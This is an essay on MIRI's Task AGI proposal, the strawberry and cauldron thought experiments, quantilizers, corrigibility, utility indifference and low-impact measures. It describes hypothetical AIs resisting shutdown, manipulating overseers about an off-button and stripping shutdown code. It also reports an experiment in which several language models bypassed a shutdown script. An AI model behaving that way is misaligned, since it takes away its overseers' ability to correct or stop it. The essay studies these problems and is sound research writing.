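# Task-directed AGI and the strawberry test: the least alignment a powerful AI would need

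## Why MIRI wanted an AI built for one bounded job

A task-directed AGI, or Task AGI, is a proposed AI that would carry out limited orders from people, one job at a time, and stop after each. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn and act at or above human level in most domains. From about 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued that the first powerful AI should be of this kind. They made much of their case through small imaginary jobs. The best known is the strawberry test, from MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else. Yudkowsky meant the test to show how hard it would be to control a powerful AI even for a very modest purpose, but it is far from obvious that it does.

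By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, he came to think that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, now called the alignment problem, and MIRI turned most of its research to it. MIRI has since lost hope of a solution in time and wants AI development to stop. Its president, Nate Soares, warns that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). The Task AGI proposal dates from an earlier, somewhat more hopeful period.

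The proposal depends on a distinction between two meanings of "alignment". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls an AI aligned if it behaves according to the values of some person, some institution or humanity as a whole. MIRI's *The Problem*, a position statement from the mid-2020s, defines alignment as the set of technical problems in reliably directing a superintelligent AI (one well beyond humans in every capacity) at the objectives its builders intended. A Task AGI would meet the second definition for one particular job without having anything like human values in general.

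### Why a harmless goal is not enough

Suppose an AI's only goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, by Yudkowsky and others, points out that even with this simple goal, a very capable AI could improve its chances by building fortresses around the button and storing energy to maintain them. (Arbital was a reference site that held much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment.) More matter and energy for the fortresses would always help a little, and anyone able to release the button or switch the AI off would be an obstacle.

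Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described several such "basic AI drives", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further. More precisely, let U be a goal, written as a score for each possible outcome, and suppose the AI picks the policy π with the highest expected score, E[U | π]. Let X be a broad class of policies, such as all those that involve gathering more resources. X is convergent if, for the great majority of goals that a short program could describe, the best policy is in X. Arbital's version sets the threshold at 90 per cent of workable goals between 20 and 1,000 bits long, a figure it describes as arbitrary. Nobody has counted these goals, and the claim rests on seeming right after one has thought through a few of them. It is therefore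 an informal argument written in mathematical notation, though I think a fairly strong one for something as general as "more resources".

According to the claim, an AI with a goal and enough skill at planning will seek power by default, even if it has no separate desire for power. There can be exceptions, so builders might deliberately construct an AI that does not gather all the resources it can. The Task AGI was an attempt at such an exception.

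### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already sorted powerful AIs by how they would serve people. Katja Grace's reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarise the scheme. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may be very long-range. Yudkowsky had once proposed giving a sovereign the goal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is to do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, as far as their wishes would then agree.

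Bostrom thought there was only a small difference between a genie and a sovereign, and he did not think it was obvious which type was safest. Each type could more or less imitate the others, and a genie may make everything depend on one human master.

Yudkowsky had practical reasons for delaying the sovereign. Extrapolated volition is an open-ended mission, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to define without implicitly building in values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends saving it for a project's second AI. If AGI is twenty years away or less, it recommends that the first be a Task AGI that performs one fairly simple "pivotal act", a single large action that ends the immediate danger from other AIs. In 2017 MIRI built a strategy around this idea, which it called "minimal aligned AGI". The plan leaves open what goals a later sovereign should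 have. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that a limited first AI does nothing to stop someone from building a badly chosen sovereign afterwards.

### What a bounded job was supposed to buy

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a Task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which can be fulfilled with a bounded amount of effort and resources. "Bake a loaf of bread" is such an order, but "make as much bread as possible" is not, since more effort always brings more bread. Yudkowsky hoped a Task AGI would have four advantages over a sovereign, each of which comes with a condition.

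A Task AGI can ask its user questions before and during the job, provided that it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Grace saw a deeper difficulty in previews, where the AI describes its plan and waits for consent. The AI cannot describe every consequence in a short conversation, so it must choose what to mention. To flag a detail that would horrify the user, it must know about the detail and be unsure whether the user would mind. An AI that is wrong about the user's values, and does not know in what way, will leave the detail out. Consent also takes time, so a project that waits for it may lose to a faster one.

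A task-directed AI's abilities can also be limited, since a small job doesn't require unlimited ability. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky put the principle as "don't run the search", meaning that it is safer for an AI never to look for dangerous plans than to look for them and reliably reject them. But greater ability is useful for most goals, so pressure towards it would arise throughout the system, and the builders would have to block it everywhere. Limiting an AGI by subject is also hard. It has no separate modules for thinking about, say, cars and planes, so the builders can't simply make it good at one and poor at the other.

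The job also has an end. It takes place in a limited region of space and time and requires a limited amount of work. This helps only if the AI's preference for the finished state stops rising as it puts in more effort. An order that sounds finite to a person does not guarantee that.

Lastly, one job should be easier to describe than everything people value. Telling an AI what "cure cancer" means, without dead patients or other side effects, is hard, but plausibly less hard than giving it a complete account of right and wrong. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how badly even one order can go. In it, a user operates an imaginary device that brings about whatever future the user specifies. The user tries to make it safe by adding a "regret button" and having the device avoid any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam then kills the user before they can reach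 the button, which satisfies the specification. A single job may leave fewer things to specify, but each of them can still go wrong.

### From "impossibly" to "insanely" difficult

Even with all four advantages, Arbital estimated that a Task AGI might only bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", while still being strong enough for a pivotal act. "Impossibly" is best read as a practical judgement. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky later wrote that none of the difficulties was impossible in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. The problem was that people had to get it right in time, on the first attempt that counted.

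In a discussion beneath the Arbital article, Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie at above 50 per cent. He also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its developers specify at all, and in keeping its goals stable as it changes. In that case, a sovereign would be perhaps 1 per cent harder to build than a genie.

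This second possibility looks more important now than it did then. MIRI later said that choosing the right goal is a real problem, but that getting any particular goal into the AI is a more fundamental one. Training tends to produce substitutes for the intended goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat rather than a concern for nutrition. If that is right, a simpler goal may help less than the fourth advantage implies. Builders who cannot reliably give an AI the goal of curing cancer gain little from that goal being simpler than the whole of ethics.

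Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, challenged the comparison on different grounds in the same discussion. He asked Yudkowsky to imagine a safe genie that consults a human at certain points, and then a "pseudo-genie" that consults the human at each of those points only with small probability. Otherwise, the pseudo-genie predicts the human's answer and acts on it. Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original genie would have failed anyway. A strict genie therefore uses much more human time just to avoid wrong predictions, most of which Christiano expected to be harmless. Predicting that people will not give orders that get them killed does not require a subtle understanding of human values.

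Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", but doubted that the genies worth building could predict people well enough. Suppose a human can see into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again, which is reasonable given its data even though it seems absurd to the person looking in. Yudkowsky thought it much easier to get a genie to make a burrito while disturbing little else than to get it to predict whether people would, all things considered, approve of the burrito.

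Neither of them had a design to test. Language models have since become good at predicting how people respond to requests, which supports Christiano's view of how difficult prediction is. But this doesn't settle whether an AI will act on its predictions. As MIRI notes, a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

Obedience also creates a problem unrelated to engineering, which Arbital calls moral hazard. Whoever commands a Task AGI holds enormous power for as long as it runs, and faces the temptation to misuse that power each time they give an order. With a sovereign, the temptation comes mostly during development, before its makers have any special power over everyone else.

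Yudkowsky nevertheless advised researchers to begin by thinking about sovereigns. People who start with a more limited AI tend to dismiss problems too early because they assume its limits solve them. Starting with a sovereign gives a fuller list of problems, and researchers can then check whether a particular Task AGI actually makes each one easier.

### Three ways to restrict the machine further

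Oracles are the most familiar restricted design. Arbital's *Oracle* treats them as a subtype of genie that only answers questions and is usually confined in some way. Yudkowsky had already argued in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that, contrary to what people often suppose, a question-answerer does pursue goals, because it must decide what to investigate and how to think in order to find good answers. An oracle can also be too restricted to matter. A machine that reported only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory might well be safe, but Yudkowsky could not see how to save the world with it.

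A known-algorithm AI would run on methods its builders understand and would not rewrite itself much. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes something like deep learning on a company's giant computing cluster, strong enough to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, with people watching every problem it works on. Its builders would give up whatever ability self-improvement brings, and might lose a race as a result. A ban on self-modification is also not enough, because an AI might build external systems to do what it could not change itself to do, just as humans, who cannot rewire their brains, built calculators to do arithmetic differently.

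Christiano doubted that self-modification needed its own category, since AI systems would end up designing AI anyway. He argued that if this year's systems are under control, their help with next year's should not make control much harder, and if they are already building things nobody wanted, control has already failed. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would probably help with design long before they helped with control. He cited Eurisko, an early program that managed some self-improvement but left every control problem to its author, Douglas Lenat. The larger problem today is that the design calls for a "known algorithm", which requires understanding both how a neural network is trained and what the trained network does inside. Engineers know the training procedure but understand only a little of what happens inside the network.

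The strangest of the three is the "behaviorist genie", which would understand matter and technology extremely well but minds hardly at all. Its builders would allow it only an approved set of crude models of people. An AI that cannot model its programmers in detail would find it hard to manipulate them. It would also be unlikely to simulate a person in enough detail for the simulation itself to suffer, a danger Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. It might still be able to invent the technology for a pivotal act. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* makes clear that the restriction rules out several obvious ways of teaching the AI what its users mean. One commenter there thought the idea improbable, because few builders would accept such a loss of ability and because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people already has something deeply wrong with it. AI development has since gone the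 other way, toward language models that learn from human writing and model people better than they model most other things.

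## Filling a cauldron: why a bounded goal does not bound effort

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Nate Soares built part of a 2017 talk at Google around the scene. The published text, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, shows how little has to be wrong with the broom's program to cause the flood. Mickey's order looks like the kind a Task AGI is meant to receive, since it concerns a single cauldron and seems finished once the cauldron is full.

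Soares supposes that Mickey writes a score U, equal to 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom looks through the actions open to it, predicts the results of each, and takes the one with the highest expected score it can find in the time available. With only two possible scores, the expected score of an action a is simply the probability that it works:

E[U | a] = 1 × P(full | a) + 0 × P(empty | a) = P(full | a)

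Suppose the broom has poured in enough water and puts the probability of success at 0.99. The remaining 0.01 covers possibilities such as a slow leak, or "full" meaning slightly above the brim. A few more buckets raise the probability to 0.999, and a reserve tank raises it to 0.9999. These steps add 0.009 and 0.0009 to the expected score. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, and U subtracts nothing for effort, so working another year for an extra millionth scores higher than stopping.

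Mickey could penalize effort. If each step took 0.001 off the broom's score, the broom would not bother with the tank. But he would also have to penalize everything else the broom might use up or damage. Soares lists a few of the terms in Mickey's real preferences: −10 if the workshop floods, −1,000,000 if someone dies, +0.2 if the result is funny, and many more that he leaves unwritten. If flooding the workshop raises the probability of a full cauldron from 0.99 to 0.9999, the broom's score rises by 0.0099 while Mickey's falls by 10. A broom that put in less effort could do very little harm even with the same incomplete score.

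### A deadline does not help

A job counts as bounded only if the AI can achieve it as fully as possible with limited space, time and effort. To try to meet this condition, Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds a deadline to the broom's order, so that the cauldron must be at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm. The goal is now limited in space and time, and the top score seems easy to reach.

The workshop still floods, because the broom can never be certain that it has succeeded. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory of having looked may be corrupt. Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory, forbids assigning a probability of exactly 1 to any such matter of fact. So for any policy short of the broom's maximum effort, there can be another that takes more effort and is slightly more likely to succeed.

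Arbital's repair keeps the same score but changes how the broom chooses. The broom accepts any policy with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and does nothing more. Once a policy passes, extra effort has no benefit. Arbital describes this as a genuine task, as far as anyone knows, but far from a safe one. Flooding the workshop also passes the threshold, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 pm.

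Every process inside the AI has to be task-like too. A component that makes memory use as efficient as possible has an open-ended goal, even if the AI's main goal is only to fill a cauldron. Soares warns that the safety of the main goal may not matter if the builders cannot tell whether some subprocess is acting as an open-ended optimizer. This is hard to tell in a neural network because its workings are so opaque.

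### Good enough, by any means

In decision theory, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. Suppose the broom is a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron. It can pour the water itself, with a 0.97 chance of success, or build a second machine that maximizes the probability of a full cauldron, with a 0.99999 chance. Both plans are acceptable and the broom has no reason to prefer either, so it could build the machine. It could equally well rewrite itself as a maximizer.

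Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, therefore describes satisficers as not "reflectively stable", meaning they need not keep their own restraint once they can change themselves. The plan "build something that tries as hard as possible" is more worrying than one odd option among millions would be, because it is short and works for almost any goal, so a search may well find it early.

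Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal until it is achieved well enough, without searching for ever better ways to do so. A mild optimizer must also not approve of building other agents that search harder. He distinguished mild optimization from low impact, the preference for plans that change little else in the world. An AI told to minimize its impact might do so as relentlessly as the broom fills its cauldron, looking for every loophole in the definition of "impact". If it also optimized mildly, it would stop once it had done the job and kept its impact fairly small.

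Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's list, preferred to leave most of these problems to learning. In his approach, an AI treats an order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, so the AI would learn to avoid them without a formula for "don't try too hard." But the AI's predictions of approval have to be accurate even in situations where nobody has checked them, and Yudkowsky doubted they would be when he imagined the tenth barrel.

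### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, gave mild optimization its best-known mathematical form, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. It starts from a distribution γ over actions that people have some reason to trust, such as how likely a human would be to take each action. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their weights under γ. If γ describes human behavior, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions a human might take.

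The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to put in the score. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which may be zero but not negative. The actions in the top fraction had a total probability of q under γ, and they must now have a total probability of 1. Each one's probability therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, while every other action drops to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

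E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a) = (1/q) E_γ[c]

So the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI imitated the human. Suppose a person might fill the cauldron in any of 1,000 equally likely ways, and only one of them floods the workshop, doing 10 units of harm. In the worst case, that way gets the highest score.

| Rule | Ways it chooses among | Chance of a flood | Expected cost |
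|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 10 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, but a determined search for an extreme apple might find the rotten one. The method also partly solves the satisficer's problem. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will rarely do it, however well it scores.

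All of this depends on γ, the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where it would come from. The guarantee also weakens when the AI makes many decisions. With q = 0.1, one choice can make an action 10 times as likely as it was for the human, but ten choices can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequential decisions, and gives an efficient algorithm for it, but someone still has to supply a trustworthy distribution over whole courses of action.

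Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when to use the method. If the score can miss unlimited losses but only limited gains, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. If it can miss unlimited gains but only limited losses, either imitation or maximization gives a better guarantee. If it can miss unlimited losses and unlimited gains, only imitation gives any guarantee.

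Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to travel forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximizing agents at the real aim in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to how much the method helps in practice.

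A more basic limit is that quantilization suits a job only if it is enough to outperform a human demonstrator by some small factor 1/q, according to *When to use quantilization*. If people would find a working plan once in a trillion attempts, q has to be around a trillionth before the AI is likely to succeed, and the harm the guarantee permits rises by a factor of a trillion. The guarantee is therefore nearly empty for the kind of job MIRI wanted a Task AGI to do, which no human team could manage.

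Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is pessimistic about limiting the amount of optimization for a related reason. Such a limit would restrict an agent's planning everywhere, and DeepMind expects it to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an AI learns to plan. In work it cites, Farquhar and colleagues trained language-model agents using approval of each step instead of rewards for distant outcomes, which avoided some elaborate ways of cheating on a reward.

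### The suspend button

Mickey might put up with an overzealous broom if he could switch it off. But when he attacks it in the film, it repairs itself and carries on. Soares considers this realistic too, for a machine that models its surroundings well enough. Resisting shutdown is another example of instrumental convergence, since staying switched on raises the machine's expected score.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used that word for an AI's disposition to let its programmers correct it. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate the people making them. It also repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and keeps correction possible as it changes itself or builds new systems. As a miniature version of the problem, they studied an AI with a shutdown button and asked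 for a score that meets five conditions:

- The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing it.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
- In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

The natural first attempt is to reward the AI for shutting down once someone has pressed the button, but the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose the broom expects 0.99 from carrying on. If shutting down earns 0.5, the broom gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it earns 1, the broom gains by having someone press it. In the second case, a broom that cannot reach the button might do something harmful on purpose to alarm Mickey into pressing it. Soares and colleagues proved that a low enough or high enough reward always makes some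 manipulation worth what the AI gives up to carry it out.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, deliberately accept a high reward for shutdown. An AI that wants only to be shut down, and has access to its own off-button, will press it and stop. The goal would work as a tripwire, since an AI that became able to escape human control would use that ability to switch itself off. They consider manipulation a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues did. That seems plausible as long as the AI can reach the button. If people withhold it until the AI has done some work, the AI has a reason to frighten or deceive them.

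Programmers might instead add penalties for deception and for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues objected that this would only lead the AI to look for unusual forms of deception that the definition fails to cover. They compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They also doubted that uncertainty about its own goal would make an AI corrigible. Suppose an AI has to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

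Uncertainty does help under favourable conditions. In an "assistance game", a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are, and can act, do nothing or let the human decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty. But these results assume that the robot is uncertain about what the human actually wants, whereas the drugging AI is uncertain about something else.

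### Utility indifference

A reward for shutdown can be too high or too low, so one might try to keep it exactly right. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) described a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

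In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI first takes an action a, then sees whether anyone has pressed the button, then acts again. Let U_N be the normal score and U_S the score for shutting down properly. The combined score is U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does. The correction f(a) is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

If the broom expects 0.99 from normal work and 1 from shutting down, the correction is −0.01, and both branches are worth 0.99. If it then finds a better pump and expects 0.999, the correction becomes −0.001. Without this correction, any good or bad luck would give the AI a reason to protect the button or press it. The correction ensures that the AI will not give up any expected utility merely to change the chance that someone presses the button. The AI still shuts down when someone presses it, because f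 depends only on the first action, so U_S determines the last one.

The method makes both branches worth E[U_N | not pressed; a], so the AI chooses its first action exactly as if nobody would ever press the button. Suppose it is starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery, and making the machines halt on a shutdown command takes a little extra work. The AI will not do that work, however small it is and however disastrous it would be for the machines to keep running, because the correction makes up for all the utility it would lose in the disaster. Soares said in his talk that the system won't tamper with the button but will readily delete any reference to it as dead code.

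A coin toss shows another failure. The AI gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching is 5. If it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, and the expected score given "not pressed" is 10. The AI therefore builds the arm, which doesn't make heads any likelier but ensures that the AI is compensated whenever the coin lands tails. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

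Soares and colleagues thought that changing how the AI reasons about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The heavy machinery problem looked harder to them. If the AI behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer until someone presses the button, it cannot also spend effort on keeping the button effective. The programmers also can't tell it to preserve shutdown at all costs, because it might then check its off-switch forever, as the broom does with its cauldron. Even "shut down" needs a definition, since halting a half-built project at once may endanger the people nearby. Arbital's *Utility indifference* still requires the AI to want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself, but the method provides no way to meet that requirement.

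### Yudkowsky's case that corrigibility is unnatural

By 2022, Yudkowsky had concluded that these failures had a deeper cause than a lack of clever formulas. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he called corrigibility "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning", meaning reasoning that picks actions by their predicted results. An AI that reasons this way has a reason to resist being shut down, because it then couldn't fetch the coffee or achieve nearly any other goal.

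Yudkowsky argued that training a machine to solve hard new problems gives it general methods for finding actions that lead to results. These methods are useful because they work far beyond the training examples, but for almost any goal, they also favor staying switched on. Corrigibility requires an exception to this. He compared training in that exception to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps how addition works, and then getting it to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might instill the exception for familiar sums, but he expected it to fail on sums far from the training examples.

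This bears on whether a limited job needs only limited alignment. A sovereign with exactly the right goals could safely ignore its off-switch, but a Task AGI has much cruder goals, so it depends on corrigibility or some other source of restraint. Yudkowsky thought that building such a sovereign and building a corrigible AGI were both unworkable on a first attempt, though he considered the second less hopeless.

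The analogy assumes a lot, though, because addition has one right answer, while a preference about being switched off can't be mistaken. Yudkowsky would reply that the AI's other goals already imply a preference, just as the rules of addition already imply 444. That is true if the AI cares only about final results and maximizes expected utility. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that the 2015 results follow straightforwardly from expected utility maximization. They might not apply to an AI that chooses in some other way.

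### Looking for a way out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley set out to find exactly which assumptions lead agents to interfere with their shutdown button. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and has a 50 per cent chance of being shut down if it leaves the button alone. The expected value of leaving it alone is 7, but guarding the button cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent and raises the expected value to 9.4. Thornley proved that, under six fairly ordinary assumptions about rational choice, any agent that prefers some future with the button unpressed to some future with it pressed will reliably choose to guard the button, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. He also argued that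 any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of futures. Someone may have no preference between careers in law and music, and still have none after the law firm adds £100 to its offer. This is different from indifference, because a person who was exactly indifferent would now choose law. Thornley's agent has preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If it runs until noon in both futures, it prefers the one with more cauldrons filled. It has no preference between a future in which it runs until noon and one in which it runs until five, even if one of them is slightly improved. It therefore doesn't need a correction that someone must recalculate after every piece of luck.

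Thornley and several colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds. The training reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to collect coins well in runs of each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random. That is encouraging, but these agents were far too simple to write software for heavy machinery. Thornley's three conditions also do not require anything an agent builds to obey shutdown too, the requirement on which utility indifference failed worst.

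Benavoli and colleagues would keep the ranking and give shutdown absolute priority. In their model, the robot prefers to shut down if the human tells it to. A valuable enough task could still outweigh obedience if obedience had only a finite weight, so they make obedience infinitely more important, the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. This solves the problem as they formulate it. In an uncertain world, though, almost every action slightly changes the chance of a failure to obey. An AI with this ranking would base every choice on even the smallest such change and might never fill the cauldron. Soares and colleagues had described this "at all costs" trap ten years earlier.

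Thornley's theorem also assumes that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with its button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that some natural solutions drop this assumption. His example is a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement, but prefers to drop it when its owner asks. An AI could likewise prefer not to interfere with requests to stop. That may not be enough if the AI searches harder than a dog does for loopholes in what counts as interfering.

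Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform considerably worse, and that the case for accepting that loss is weaker than its supporters suppose. An AI may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, so survival could serve one goal without serving them all. A global catastrophe would also badly hinder many goals. This is a fair criticism of the claim that nearly every AI would resist shutdown when it matters most. It is less reassuring if training tends to produce substitutes for the goals developers intended, because a substitute for respecting what people want may not protect anyone.

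Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made a more radical proposal in 2024, which was to make corrigibility the AI's only goal. Under the 2015 conditions, the AI's normal goal competes with the effort needed to keep the button working, but Harms's AI has no separate normal goal. It fills the cauldron because the person in charge asked it to, and it keeps itself correctable because that is its goal. On this view, Yudkowsky's arithmetic analogy no longer applies, since letting people correct it is not an exception to anything else the AI is trying to do. Harms also hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help its developers find and repair the remaining flaws.

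The proposal removes the conflict between goals, but developers must still get one particular goal into an AI, and that goal has no agreed definition. Harms offered only a provisional formula. An AI that maximized its own correctability might also take absurdly extreme measures to increase it, so it would still need mild optimization. A perfectly corrigible AI also serves whoever controls it, which makes the moral hazard of a Task AGI as bad as it could be.

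### Language models and the off-switch

None of these theories describes how companies build language models, but researchers have begun to test whether such models resist shutdown. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

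Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, though Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its resistance to 2 per cent. Most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt instead, which is odd because developers normally use the system prompt for orders that override the user's.

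Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the models stopped resisting. They also didn't resist when told that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, though a model trying to survive should have resisted harder. The models originally seem to have behaved more like the broom, finishing the job they had been given because nobody had made clear that stopping came first. These results are weak evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view. He had warned that many arguments against being corrected might occur to an AI only at high levels of intelligence, so compliance from these models does little to refute him, and a better-worded instruction removed nearly all the resistance that might have supported him.

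## Painting every car pink: how to limit side effects

The broom's score counted only the cauldron, so flooding the workshop didn't lower it. In March 2016, Yudkowsky posed the same problem on a much larger scale. He wanted a design for an AGI that people could safely tell to "just" paint all the cars on Earth pink. The job is pointless, but an AI that could reach every car could also do a great deal else to the world. The job is therefore a fair stand-in for the large ones MIRI hoped to give a Task AGI.

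A powerful AI could follow the order in several ways that nobody wants. It could fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or paint everything on Earth in case some of it counts as a car. It could paint the cars white, because white paint is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. It could build nanomachines, robots on the scale of molecules, that paint the cars and then go on copying themselves. Apart from getting the AI to grasp the goal in the first place, Yudkowsky asked for four things:

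- The AI paints the cars and does nothing further. It also doesn't build a second AI that paints the cars and then carries on.
- It doesn't shoot or run over people who stand between it and a car, or use poisonous paint to save money.
- It has an abort button that stops the nanomachines as well as the AI.
- It doesn't improve itself or take more resources than the painting requires, and it asks its users before developing new technology or using new resources.

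A list of separate penalties like Mickey's would have to cover everything people care about, and it would have no penalty for anything new that the AI later became able to damage.

### Big changes instead of bad ones

Arbital's *Low impact* describes a way to avoid writing that list. The AI would prefer plans that change little beyond the job itself. Whether a change is bad depends on nearly everything people value, but whether it is big might be simpler to judge, and an AI could learn to do so from a manageable amount of training. An AI that avoided all big changes would also avoid big bad ones that nobody had thought of. If this worked, a powerful AI could be fairly safe without learning human values, which would lower the minimum alignment it needs.

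The obvious measure of impact, the number of things the AI affects, fails because every action affects everything at least slightly. Moving a thumb shifts atoms on the other side of the galaxy a tiny amount through gravity. Every plan would therefore get the same maximum penalty, and the penalty wouldn't affect the AI's choice. A weak AI with a crude model of the world might not notice these connections, so it could behave well in training and then stop limiting its side effects once it understood more physics.

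A better definition measures how far things move. Let π₀ be a policy of doing nothing, and let o be the outcome. The penalty for a policy π is the expected distance between the two outcomes:

penalty(π) = E[ distance( (o | π₀), (o | π) ) ]

Someone still has to define a distance that gives sensible answers whether the AI represents the world in terms of atoms, quarks or chess moves.

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier proposed utility indifference, and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein proposed a version of this idea that compares the world in which someone switches the AI on with the world in which nobody ever does. The comparison would use many measurable features of the world, and the AI would receive a penalty if they differed between the two.

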